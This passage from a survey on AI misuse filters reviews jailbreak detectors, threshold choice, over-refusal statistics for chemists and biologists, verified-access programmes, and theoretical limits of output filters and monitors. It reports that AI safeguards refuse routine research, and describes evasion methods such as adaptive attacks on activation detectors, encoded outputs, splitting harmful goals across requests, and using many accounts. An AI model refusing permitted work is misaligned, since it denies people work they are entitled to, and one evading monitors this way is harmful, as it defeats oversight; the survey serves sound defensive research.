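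Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, stay closer to pure anomaly detection. They found that JBShield, an earlier detector based on activations, failed against attackers who knew how it worked, and built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). RTV needs harmless and plainly harmful prompts for calibration, but no jailbreaks. It first computes a "refusal direction" at each of three layers, which is the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds of prompt. For each of the last five tokens of a new prompt, it measures how closely the activations align with that direction:

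F(layer, token) = cos(refusal direction at that layer, activations of that token)

The cosine runs from −1 to 1. Three layers and five tokens give 15 numbers, and RTV calculates their Mahalanobis distance from the harmless prompts, d₊, and from the plainly harmful ones, d₋. The anomaly score is the smaller of the two:

M = min(d₊, d₋)

In the test, harmless and plainly harmful prompts both had a median score of 2.7, because RTV treats both groups as normal and leaves the harmful ones to the model's refusal training. The jailbreaks that had defeated the older detector had a median score of 7.1. RTV caught all 164 of them at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 81% of them at 1%.

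An attacker who knows every detail of RTV has to suppress the model's refusal while reproducing a harmless prompt's alignment with the refusal direction at several layers. These goals conflict because suppressing refusal changes that alignment. Derya and Sunar's strongest attack of this kind succeeded on 7% of prompts and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on the older detector.

RTV is weaker against attacks written in natural language. It caught every prompt from five of nine standard types of attack, but only 58% of those that another language model wrote in fluent prose. All the experiments used one model with 8 billion parameters, so the method would need testing on larger models.

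### Confidence in the first token

Chen and colleagues use probabilities that the guarded model already computes when it writes a reply. Before writing each token, a model computes a logit for every possible token and converts the logits into probabilities with a softmax. In several models, the highest probability for the first token of the reply tended to be lower after a jailbreak than after a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the attacker's instructions and the model's safety training.

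Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection, increases the difference in two ways. It adds a short, encouraging instruction before the prompt, which raises the model's confidence more for harmless requests. It also divides the logits by a temperature, τ, before converting them:

confidence = highest value of softmax(logits ÷ τ)

The temperature, τ, can change which of two prompts looks more suspicious. In an example from Chen and colleagues with three possible tokens, the logits 10, 9 and 1 give a confidence of 0.73 when τ is 1, and the logits 10, 8 and 8 give 0.79. When τ is 2, the values become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The researchers chose the best temperature on training data that included attacks, so the method needs some examples of harm, though far fewer than a full classifier does.

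Across six open models and four groups of attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.99. Detection increased the time for a batch from 394 seconds to 396. Without the added instruction, one model was more confident after optimised jailbreaks than after harmless prompts, and the AUC fell to 0.05. When attackers knew both the model and the detector, the AUC on a different model was 0.48.

The main tests used models from 2023. Many newer models write out reasoning before the answer, so their first token may be a poor indicator of whether they will comply. Confidence can also be low for harmless reasons, such as when a good answer could begin in many ways. Developers would have to repeat the measurements on their own model and include specialist questions among the harmless prompts.

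### Unusual chemistry and harmful chemistry

A chemistry filter will receive both usual and unusual prompts, and some of each will be harmful. The table shows how a detector trained only on general traffic would probably handle each of the four combinations.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A technician asks how to label waste bottles. The detector correctly passes it. | Someone asks in plain words for help with a weapon. The detector may miss it. |
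| Unusual | A chemist pastes in a page of specialist notation. The detector may wrongly flag it. | Someone disguises a request with an unfamiliar jailbreak. The detector may catch it. |

Experiments on other subjects suggest that these detectors can both miss harmful prompts and flag harmless ones. Plainly harmful requests were more typical than safe ones by Mahalanobis distance, and the two groups had the same median RTV score. JailDAM's precision fell sharply on harmless subjects that were new to it.

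Developers can reduce the false alarms by including professional chemistry in the data that define normal use. A supplier of chemistry software could go further and build the reference set from its own customers' work, so that notation rare in general chat counts as normal. T3 reached an AUC of around 0.9 on most benchmarks with about 1,000 harmless prompts, which suggests that a small, well-chosen set could be enough to start with.

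Widening the definition of normal can make harmful technical requests harder to detect, because they may then have more close neighbours in the reference set. The reference set must also be free of harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues tried a dataset whose "safe" examples contained a lot of toxic text and differed only slightly from the harmful ones, and every method they tested did about as well as guessing. A company that builds its reference set from raw logs could introduce the same problem by including successful attacks it never noticed.

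No published test appears to have measured a pure anomaly detector on dangerous chemistry. A useful test would include prompts from each of the four cells and measure the share that the detector flags in each. The harmless prompts should include a branch of professional chemistry that is missing from the reference set, as medical images were missing in the test of JailDAM. A single AUC for general chat against disguised attacks would not show the two errors that matter most.

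### What a flag can justify

An anomaly flag is best used to escalate a prompt to a second classifier. The production cascade that Cunningham and colleagues described sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, so a detector that flags 5% of ordinary prompts is practical as an additional trigger. A false alarm leads only to a second check. A developer should let either the probe or the anomaly detector trigger escalation, because requiring both to agree would make the system miss the unfamiliar attacks that the anomaly detector is meant to find.

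Ganguly and colleagues similarly recommend a quick check for unusual prompts and a slower method that reasons about intent in borderline cases. The slower method has to understand disguised text, because escalating a prompt to it achieves nothing if it passes everything it cannot interpret.

A flag can also be a good reason for human review, preferably of a small sample or of cases flagged by more than one signal. Reviewers need to know enough chemistry to recognise legitimate notation, and companies have to keep their promises about the privacy of conversations. A single strange prompt is a weak reason to suspend an account.

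Refusing a prompt requires stronger evidence than a detector with a 5% false-positive rate can provide. That rate is a hundred times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their production system. The exception is a service with a very narrow purpose. Ganguly and colleagues found that nearly all methods could separate mathematics problems from unrelated topics such as cookery, so a mathematics tutor could reasonably decline to discuss anything else.

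Misuse of a specialist service is harder to detect when it concerns the same subject as the legitimate work. In *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that plays patients for medical students. They count unprofessional and off-task messages as jailbreaks, so most of their examples are much milder than attempts to get help with a weapon. The detector scores each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and distraction, and a second model uses the four scores to classify it.

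This detector was trained on people's labels, which gave it an advantage over one trained only on normal use. On 281 messages from conversations not used in training, the precision of its seven versions ranged from 58% to 75%. Even with the best version, a quarter of the flagged messages were legitimate. A company offering a chemistry assistant should expect at least as much difficulty and send flagged messages for a second check.

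### Finding new attacks and retraining on them

Developers can also run anomaly detection over stored conversations, group the unusual prompts by similarity, and examine the groups for a shared technique. This use tolerates more false alarms because a mistake only takes up a reviewer's time and does not interrupt anybody's work. Once reviewers confirm a new jailbreak, the team can train the ordinary classifiers to recognise it.

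In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured how few examples this retraining needs. They started from a handful of observed jailbreaks and had a language model write many more in the same style, a step they call proliferation. They used the enlarged set to adapt five defences. After seeing one example of each attack strategy, the most effective defence, a fine-tuned input classifier, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on further attacks of the same kinds and more than 15 on a set of different attacks.

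*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* found a similar effect in tests that did not involve proliferation. It tested detectors on conversations that begin innocently and become harmful over several turns. The detectors failed when their training included no such conversations, but they improved dramatically with five to ten examples and remained reliable on the original test data. This experiment also qualifies the good results on unseen attacks, because a detector can generalise to one new type of attack and miss another completely.

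A chemistry team can apply these findings whenever reviewers find a new jailbreak. A helpful-only model writes variants that apply the same technique to different blocked topics. Like the original training data, the variants need harmless counterparts in the same form. The team then retrains the classifier, tests it on variants and specialist questions kept out of training, and resets the threshold before deploying it.

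Peng and colleagues started with known attacks. In practice, finding the first example of an attack may take longer than the retraining, and the attacker keeps whatever the model revealed in the meantime. The delay matters less when a novice asks many questions than when an expert asks one, because each further question is another chance to detect the attack.

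## Setting thresholds and counting the cost to chemists

A lower threshold stops more attacks but interrupts more harmless work. Most users of a general assistant would hardly notice the extra interruptions, but chemists might run into them every week.

### Choosing a threshold

In principle, a developer could weigh the two kinds of error directly and block an exchange whenever:

probability of harm × cost of a missed attack > probability of no harm × cost of a wrong block

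Developers tend to decide how many false positives they will accept, then catch as many attacks as they can within that limit. They could instead set the threshold by comparing the harm of a missed attack with the harm of a wrong block. If a missed attack were a million times as bad, the system should block anything with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Developers tend not to do this because nobody can credibly quantify the harm of help with a chemical weapon, and a classifier's scores are unlikely to be accurate for such small probabilities.

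Sharma and colleagues did this for their chemical-weapons classifiers with two public datasets: WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. They tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on WildChat conversations with several turns
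- a false-positive rate of at most 5% on WildChat conversations with a single turn
- at most 5 percentage points of extra refusals on OR-Bench

The table applies these limits to four pairs of thresholds, with invented results. The last column is not part of the rule.

| Input and output thresholds | Attacks caught | WildChat, several turns (limit 0.5) | WildChat, single turn (limit 5) | OR-Bench (limit 5) | Specialist chemistry blocked |
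|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 98% | 0.9 | 4 | 8 | 31% |
| 0.5 and 0.4 | 95% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 94% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 86% | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4% |

The first pair breaks two limits, so the rule selects the second. The third pair catches one percentage point fewer attacks than the second but blocks less than half as much specialist chemistry. That advantage doesn't affect the choice because none of the rule's limits is specific to chemistry. If 2% of conversations concerned chemistry, a filter could block a quarter of them and still add only 0.5 percentage points to overall refusals. A developer can prevent this by adding a fourth limit, such as blocking at most 10% of specialist chemistry, which would make the rule select the third pair.

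Changing the threshold cannot fix a classifier that ranks exchanges badly, as the open guard Shieldstral did in LatchBio's biology test, with an AUC of 0.41. Its most accurate threshold flagged nothing, because 40 of the 73 tasks were legitimate and flagging nothing classified all of those correctly. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing a threshold, and a worse one as attacks become rarer.

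### What a flag says about the user

Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic than in any test set. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges, ten of which are dangerous, and its filter catches 95% of the dangerous ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 5,000 | 9,994,990 | 9,999,990 |

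The chance that a flagged exchange is dangerous is 9.5 ÷ 5,009.5, or 0.19%, so the filter flags about 527 exchanges for each dangerous one it catches. Catching all ten dangerous exchanges would raise that chance only to 0.20%. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90% would raise it to 1.9%, and 98% of flags would still be false.

Blocking on this evidence can be reasonable, because a harmless user loses only one answer. Suspending accounts automatically would be very hard to justify, since it would punish thousands of innocent people to stop nine or ten dangerous ones. Reviewing every flag by hand is impractical. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours. If ten million exchanges were one day's traffic, the company would need about 52 full-time reviewers who understood chemistry.

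Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but often weaker than they look. Suppose that one user in a million is dangerous, and that a classifier flags 95% of dangerous requests and 0.05% of harmless ones. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous by 1,900, so two independent flags would raise the probability to about 78%. But a classifier that wrongly flags one question about industrial toxicology will probably flag the next. If it flags 26% of a specialist's harmless questions, each flag multiplies the odds by only about 3.7, and after five flags the probability is still below 0.1%. Reviewers should compare an account with others doing similar work before suspending it.

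### How the average hides chemists

Sharma and colleagues tested their 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on a sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, half of them single-turn. They also used the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and in the harder GPQA. The last column shows the chance that someone who asks 40 independent questions, each in its own conversation, is blocked at least once.

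| Material | Blocked by the classifiers | At least one block in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations | 0.38 points added | 14% |
| Chemistry conversations | 3.4 points added | 75% |
| MMLU chemistry | 1.50% | 45% |
| GPQA chemistry | 26.05% | Almost certain |

The figure for chemistry conversations is 1 − 0.966⁴⁰, or about 0.75. The guarded model itself had already refused 3.6% of these conversations, so about 7% went unanswered in total. Some of the blocks may have been correct, because the researchers selected the conversations with a prompt that checked only whether they were about chemistry. The GPQA figure is more useful as a warning about specialist material than as a forecast for working chemists, because their questions are mostly not exam questions.

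The assumption that the questions are independent also matters, because a chemist's questions tend to resemble one another, so blocks will cluster. Suppose one chemist in ten works in a field where the filter blocks 34% of questions, and it never blocks the rest. The average is still 3.4%, or about 1.4 blocks in 40 questions, but nine chemists see none and the tenth sees about 14. To find that chemist, a developer has to measure refusals by field.

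### Comparing refusal rates fairly

Cunningham and colleagues compare their production system's 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, an apparent improvement of more than sevenfold, but the two figures measure different things. The earlier figure is a percentage-point increase in refused conversations, under limits that allowed up to 0.5 points on WildChat. The later figure is the share of queries flagged, and the later work generally calibrated its classifiers to a stricter 0.1% on WildChat.

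Their own version of the earlier design, with separate input and output classifiers, provides a better baseline.

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | Refusals per ten million queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Production system with a probe | 0.050% | 5,000 |

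On this comparison, the production system refused about a third fewer queries than the earlier design. It refused nearly 40% more than the cascade that came before it, but it cost far less to run and red teamers found serious weaknesses less often. Even these four rates are not perfectly comparable, because the systems ran at different times and the last was a shadow deployment whose refusals never reached users. A live filter may record more refusals, because people who get blocked often rephrase and try again.

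Cunningham and colleagues do not report a separate rate for chemistry. In 2025, the classifiers added about nine times as many refusals on chemistry conversations as on general ones. If that ratio still held, the production system would block about 0.45% of chemistry questions, and a chemist who asked 40 questions would have a 16% chance of at least one block. This estimate is a guess, but it would be a large improvement on 75%.

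The probe may make the ratio worse, because it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, though the researchers do not say how many more. The second stage only partly corrects this, because the probe supplies 55% of the final score. If a toxicologist's question gets a logit of 5 from the probe and −3 from the external classifier, the final logit is 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 3 = 1.4. This is above the blocking threshold of 1 from the earlier example, so the system blocks the reply even though the external classifier scored it as harmless.

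### Refusals of real research tasks in biology

The most detailed recent evidence on professional work comes from biology. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) had 14 specialists write 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional tasks that each hide a biological hazard in attached data. They tested 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model work with files and tools. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

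Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the model could reason about the task. GPT-5.5, for example, refused 4% of routine tasks itself, while OpenAI's filter blocked another 40%. The gap in refusal rates between routine and hazardous tasks widened from the lowest biosafety level to the third, so the filters seem to have affected legitimate work most when it involved more dangerous organisms.

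The refusal rates are not false-positive rates. Wintermute and colleagues say that the routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and a cautious company could defensibly refuse some of them. The design also makes filters look bad, because the routine tasks contain alarming words and the hazardous ones do not. Across the 16 combinations, refusal rates on the two kinds of task were closely correlated (r = 0.91), which the researchers interpret as a sign that filters react to surface wording. But providers that set lower thresholds for all biology would produce the same correlation. Stronger evidence for the researchers' interpretation is how often the filters blocked the legitimate task and passed the hazardous one.

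*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 frontier models on biological research prompts and notes that companies' claims of fewer false refusals in scientific work have no shared evidence behind them. A chemistry version could pair routine tasks that name toxic substances with hazards that only a structure file reveals. Until one exists, buyers have little evidence for judging these claims.

### Larger classifiers and better training data

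Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the exam questions. However, Sharma and colleagues compared them with robustness fixed at only 20%, and the benefit could be different at the higher robustness a useful filter would need.

The cascade makes a larger second stage practical. Tripling the external classifier's compute would raise the production system's total from about 3.5% of the older filters' compute to about 10%.

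Retraining on wrongly blocked topics can also help quickly. In summer 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes an immunologist, Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the word "cancer" had triggered a flag. This was a single complaint, but Anthropic also acknowledged a high number of false positives.

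According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted this drawback because avoiding it would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests triggered about 85% fewer blocks. Anthropic gave no figure for chemistry, and said only that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use content, which has both beneficial and harmful applications.

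The update mostly helped people with health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that professionals still could not use the model for biological research or drug development. The company counts a false positive only when a classifier flags content outside its intended scope, and these subjects are within that scope. Blocking a toxicologist's routine question therefore counts as a correct detection, so a filter can have a very low false-positive rate and still be useless to a whole profession.

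### Softer blocks and appeals

A company can also make each false positive less disruptive. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps normally pass it to a less capable model and tell the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Claude Opus 5 as the substitute for both chemistry and biology. A chemist who only needs a competent answer may lose little. Developers who use the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the substitution themselves, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that without it, flagged requests were refused outright.

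The classifiers also check files, search results and saved memory, so an innocent question about a spreadsheet could be blocked because one cell names a substance. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers stop before the reply begins. It explains that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Even with a low rate, the base-rate calculation means that most of the people charged may have had no harmful purpose.

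Anthropic's help page offers a feedback button for wrongly blocked chemistry questions. The feedback helps the company narrow its filters, but the user does not get a decision on the blocked question. An appeal would send the exchange to a reviewer with chemical training, who could release the answer and add the missing topic to the constitution. This would take far less work than reviewing every flag. If 2% of the 5,000 harmless users in the earlier example appealed, reviewers would have 100 cases. The company would have to limit appeals per account and keep its explanations general, so that attackers could not work out the threshold from the decisions.

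### Verified access for professionals

Companies can also set different thresholds for people whose work they have checked. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers". Selected institutions can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse.

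A second programme, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires an organisation to verify its identity and affiliation and show that the research fits its institution's mission. The organisation also needs safeguards against misuse by its own staff, with a named person in charge of them, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI also gives vetted users access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised life-sciences model. In May, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the company would sponsor access for outside developers working on pandemic preparedness.

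Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for biology. Neither company says any of these programmes is for chemists. A medicinal chemist at a drug company might qualify through therapeutic research, but a chemist who works on pesticides or industrial solvents would fit the descriptions less easily.

In Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity professionals, how much the safeguards block depends heavily on the user's access tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes 50 trial runs of multistage cyber operations. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 at the first prompt. With the first tier, for defensive work, they blocked 46 at some point. With the second, for authorised simulated attacks, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The 46 blocks may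 have been appropriate, since a defender does not normally need to carry out a whole attack. But a chemistry programme could easily approve toxicologists and still block most of their work, so its developers should test each tier on the tasks its members do.

Verification is also imperfect evidence of good intentions. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". A professional affiliation can justify a higher threshold for dual-use questions, but it does not justify switching the filter off.

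Strict checks also exclude people with legitimate needs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, recommends transparent and consistent criteria so that responsible users can show that they are legitimate. OpenAI's programmes are for organisations, and individual researchers cannot currently join the second tier of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme. A chemistry programme with similar rules would exclude independent consultants, many teachers and most students, who would still face the same threshold as the general public.

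## What an output filter cannot decide

Better training data and well-chosen thresholds reduce a filter's errors but cannot eliminate them. A filter has only text to work with, so it cannot determine what the reader already knows, what they will do with an answer, or whether they can decode something in it that looks meaningless to everybody else. Researchers have proved some of these limits mathematically. The proofs rule out a perfect filter, but they are much less useful for predicting how often a real one will fail.

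### Text with a hidden meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, asked whether a filter that reads only a model's output can ever establish that the output is acceptable. Their argument has three premises:

1. The filter judges meaning. If it forbids a text, it must also forbid any reversibly transformed version of that text, such as an encrypted copy, when the recipient can reverse the transformation.
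2. The model can apply any transformation that a user describes to its own output.
3. The user may know a transformation that the filter does not know.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to n tokens long, and let P be the set of texts that the filter can consistently allow. The theorem is that only two filters satisfy all three premises:

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The filter must therefore block everything or allow everything. For any text it might allow, some reversible transformation turns that text into a forbidden one. The filter cannot rule out that the user knows this transformation, so the first premise requires it to block the harmless-looking text too.

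The proof depends heavily on the word "may" in the third premise. In theory, any harmless-looking answer could be a coded message, but hardly any are. The theorem shows that developers cannot eliminate a filter's errors by analysing the output more thoroughly, but it gives no estimate of how common those errors are.

The model also has to learn the transformation, usually from the user's explanation in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover filters that use the prompt as well as the output. An exchange classifier is such a filter, and an input classifier that blocks any attempt to set up a code also falls outside the theorem.

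The second premise is only partly true of current models, which make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. A code tool can remove that obstacle, because the model no longer has to carry out the transformation itself. A company that adds such a tool to a chemistry assistant should therefore let the filter read the tool's inputs and outputs.

The same paper's second result concerns filters that judge computer programs. It relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 proof that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The researchers concede that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. They compare the practical problem to virus detection, which is also unreliable against skilled opponents. Companies still use virus scanners because stopping most attacks is worth the cost.

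A service can avoid much of the difficulty by returning only answers that somebody has approved in advance. That could suit a telephone line for poisoning emergencies or a safety terminal in a factory, but it would make a general assistant nearly useless.

### Prompts that a faster filter cannot check

The second limit comes from computing power, because a filter normally uses much less of it than the model it protects. The main theorem of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) is that for every sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a second source of prompts that make that model produce harmful output, where no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

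The filter in this theorem has access to the model's behaviour during training but not to its internals during use. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle is quick to set but takes a fixed, much longer time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates, but these are only known to be hard under unproven assumptions.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness, and the researchers admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The proof doesn't show that a commercial chat model can be attacked like this, or that a filter would miss most ordinary jailbreaks.

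Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal more than $60 million. The example is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it is weaker evidence about chat models, because the Ethereum flaw was in software that people were using, whereas the researchers designed their model for the proof.

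They also prove that a prompt filter can fail even when it has far more computing power, if the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance through a shared secret key. A company can defend against that case through internal security, by controlling who trains its models and who can alter them.

A separate theorem shows that an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and the reply together, can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This proof again uses a specially constructed model, and it assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access while running. The researchers point out that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their result therefore matters most for replies whose consequences are hard to judge, including some about chemistry.

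They conclude that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety alone. A probe partly addresses this because it reads the model's own activations. The theorems don't apply directly to probes, but that doesn't prove a probe will work. Glukhov and colleagues left such methods out of their 2023 analysis and expected guarantees for them to be hard to establish too.

In practice, developers can keep the gap in ability between the classifier and the guarded model small. When a company replaces the guarded model with a stronger one, it should also consider training the classifier from a stronger base.

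### Permitted answers that add up

A filter can judge every exchange correctly and still fail to prevent harm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the problem formally. A user splits a harmful goal, h, into requests q₁ to qₖ, which achieve h together but not individually. If a policy forbids only text that achieves h, a perfect filter would pass every request.

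In January 2025, a man who had used ChatGPT in his preparations set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel. His reported questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people have innocent reasons to ask that, so a good filter would not refuse it.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure the problem by what an attacker learns. Suppose the attacker gives the right answer to a forbidden question a probability of p₀ before talking to the model and p₁ afterwards. The leakage is:

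leakage = p₁ × ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)

If the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry. Splitting up the questions leaked more information on average than a standard jailbreak method, and a general guard model flagged few of the exchanges. In chemistry, the difference was statistically clear with only one of the two attacking models.

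A filter can limit the total information leaked over many answers by limiting how much each one leaks. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most k × ε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another, which is zero in the simplest case. The filter can enforce the limit on each answer by returning the real answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The share of real answers is then ε divided by the most that any single answer could leak.

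The table shows this for a hypothetical service that allows each person a total leakage of 1 and whose worst single answer would leak 0.5.

| Questions per person | Leakage allowed per answer | Share of real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |

Nobody would use a chemistry assistant that answered only one question in fifty. No company could run this scheme anyway, because it would have to know what each attacker already believes and how much the worst possible answer would reveal. The calculation still shows that limiting what somebody can learn from a hundred answers by making each one slightly safer would make the assistant much less useful.

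Glukhov and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that an attacker has to know which pieces to request and how they fit together. A novice in chemistry often lacks this knowledge, although another model may be able to supply some of it. An expert is more likely to have it but has less to gain from the answers.

### Watching conversations and accounts

The direct remedy is to give the monitor more context, and the smallest step is to include the whole conversation instead of a single exchange. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents using software tools to carry out tasks. Their proposed monitors, which evaluate the agent's actions as well as users' messages, separated split-up attacks from harmless work with an AUC of 0.95.

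AUC does not measure timing, so the researchers also recorded when each monitor first raised the alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between the point when the agent first committed to something harmful and the action that completed the attack. Flagging the first innocent step would interrupt a great deal of legitimate work, and a warning after the last step is too late. Every monitor did poorly on split-up attacks by this measure.

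These were tasks for agents, written and simulated with the help of a single language model, and none of the results is specific to chemistry. When calculating detection rates, the researchers also allowed up to 10% of harmless transcripts to be flagged, which is far too many for a system that blocks people.

Results also vary widely between monitors. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that one conversation-level monitor caught only 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15% of the other conversations.

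A user can start a new conversation at any time, so the next step is to monitor the account. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, designed a monitor with a selective memory. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier scores each prompt that a user sends, in any conversation.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of that user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are.
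3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the stored prompts together and judges whether they form a pattern of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the system refuses further requests from that account.

Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent. The simulated users sent up to 400 prompts each, so the last 30 could be a small and unrepresentative part of what a user had asked. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stored prompts raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller guard model, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge has to be good at connecting separate pieces of evidence.

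The test used questions about biology and cybersecurity. Large numbers of harmless prompts still caused many false alarms, and the method relies on the company being able to trace every prompt to the person who sent it. Verified access helps with tracing, since an institution that has confirmed its researchers' identities is easier to monitor fairly than a set of anonymous accounts.

When an attacker uses several accounts, the monitor has to compare them. Anthropic has done this after the event, uncovering a cyber-espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, each containing small tasks that looked innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that attempts this in real time.

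An ordinary monitor first scores each request. The system then converts the request into an embedding and assigns it to clusters of similar requests from all users. It adds up the highest suspicion scores in each cluster, and if the total crosses a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review that none would have triggered alone. About 99% of traffic never reaches this review, so most users notice no delay.

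The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among harmless conversations. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns and refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. When the ratio was ten to one, both did better, and the new system still outperformed the monitor.

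The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real attacks on a chat service are likely to be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. Brown and colleagues say the method helps but "does not solve" the problem. Unexpectedly, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them tend to try similar versions from several accounts.

Clustering could easily go wrong in chemistry. Forty students working on the same toxicology assignment would send forty similar requests, several of them mildly suspicious. The model that reads the cluster would need to recognise coursework, so developers should include examples of it in the test data. Comparing accounts also means analysing many innocent people's conversations together, and companies should decide beforehand how long they keep the data and who can read it.

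### What the words leave out in chemistry

The limits described so far apply to any subject. They are worse in chemistry, because how dangerous a passage is can depend on its purpose, accuracy and completeness, and it may be impossible to judge any of these from the text alone.

Suppose an accident report explains that a batch overheated because an operator added one ingredient too quickly. A plant manager could use this explanation to prevent another accident, but someone running an illegal laboratory could use it to work out what went wrong with their own batch. A filter that sees only the explanation must treat both readers alike. Reading the prompt as well helps only if the user is honest about their purpose.

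Glukhov and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. Limiting what attackers can learn from a system also limits what legitimate users can learn, and the loss is greatest for users whose questions most resemble the attackers'. A toxicologist could lose a lot where a gardener loses almost nothing, which is consistent with the refusal rates that specialists already experience. A better classifier can reduce this loss, but it cannot eliminate it while attackers and legitimate users need the same facts.

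A filter also can't run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right. Fluent instructions may contain a mistake that makes them useless, and a short remark may contain the one correction that matters. The hidden measure of harm in Ball and colleagues' output theorem is a fair description of this situation. They compare this measure to nature evaluating the result, and in some cases the only way to learn how harmful an action is would be to carry it out.

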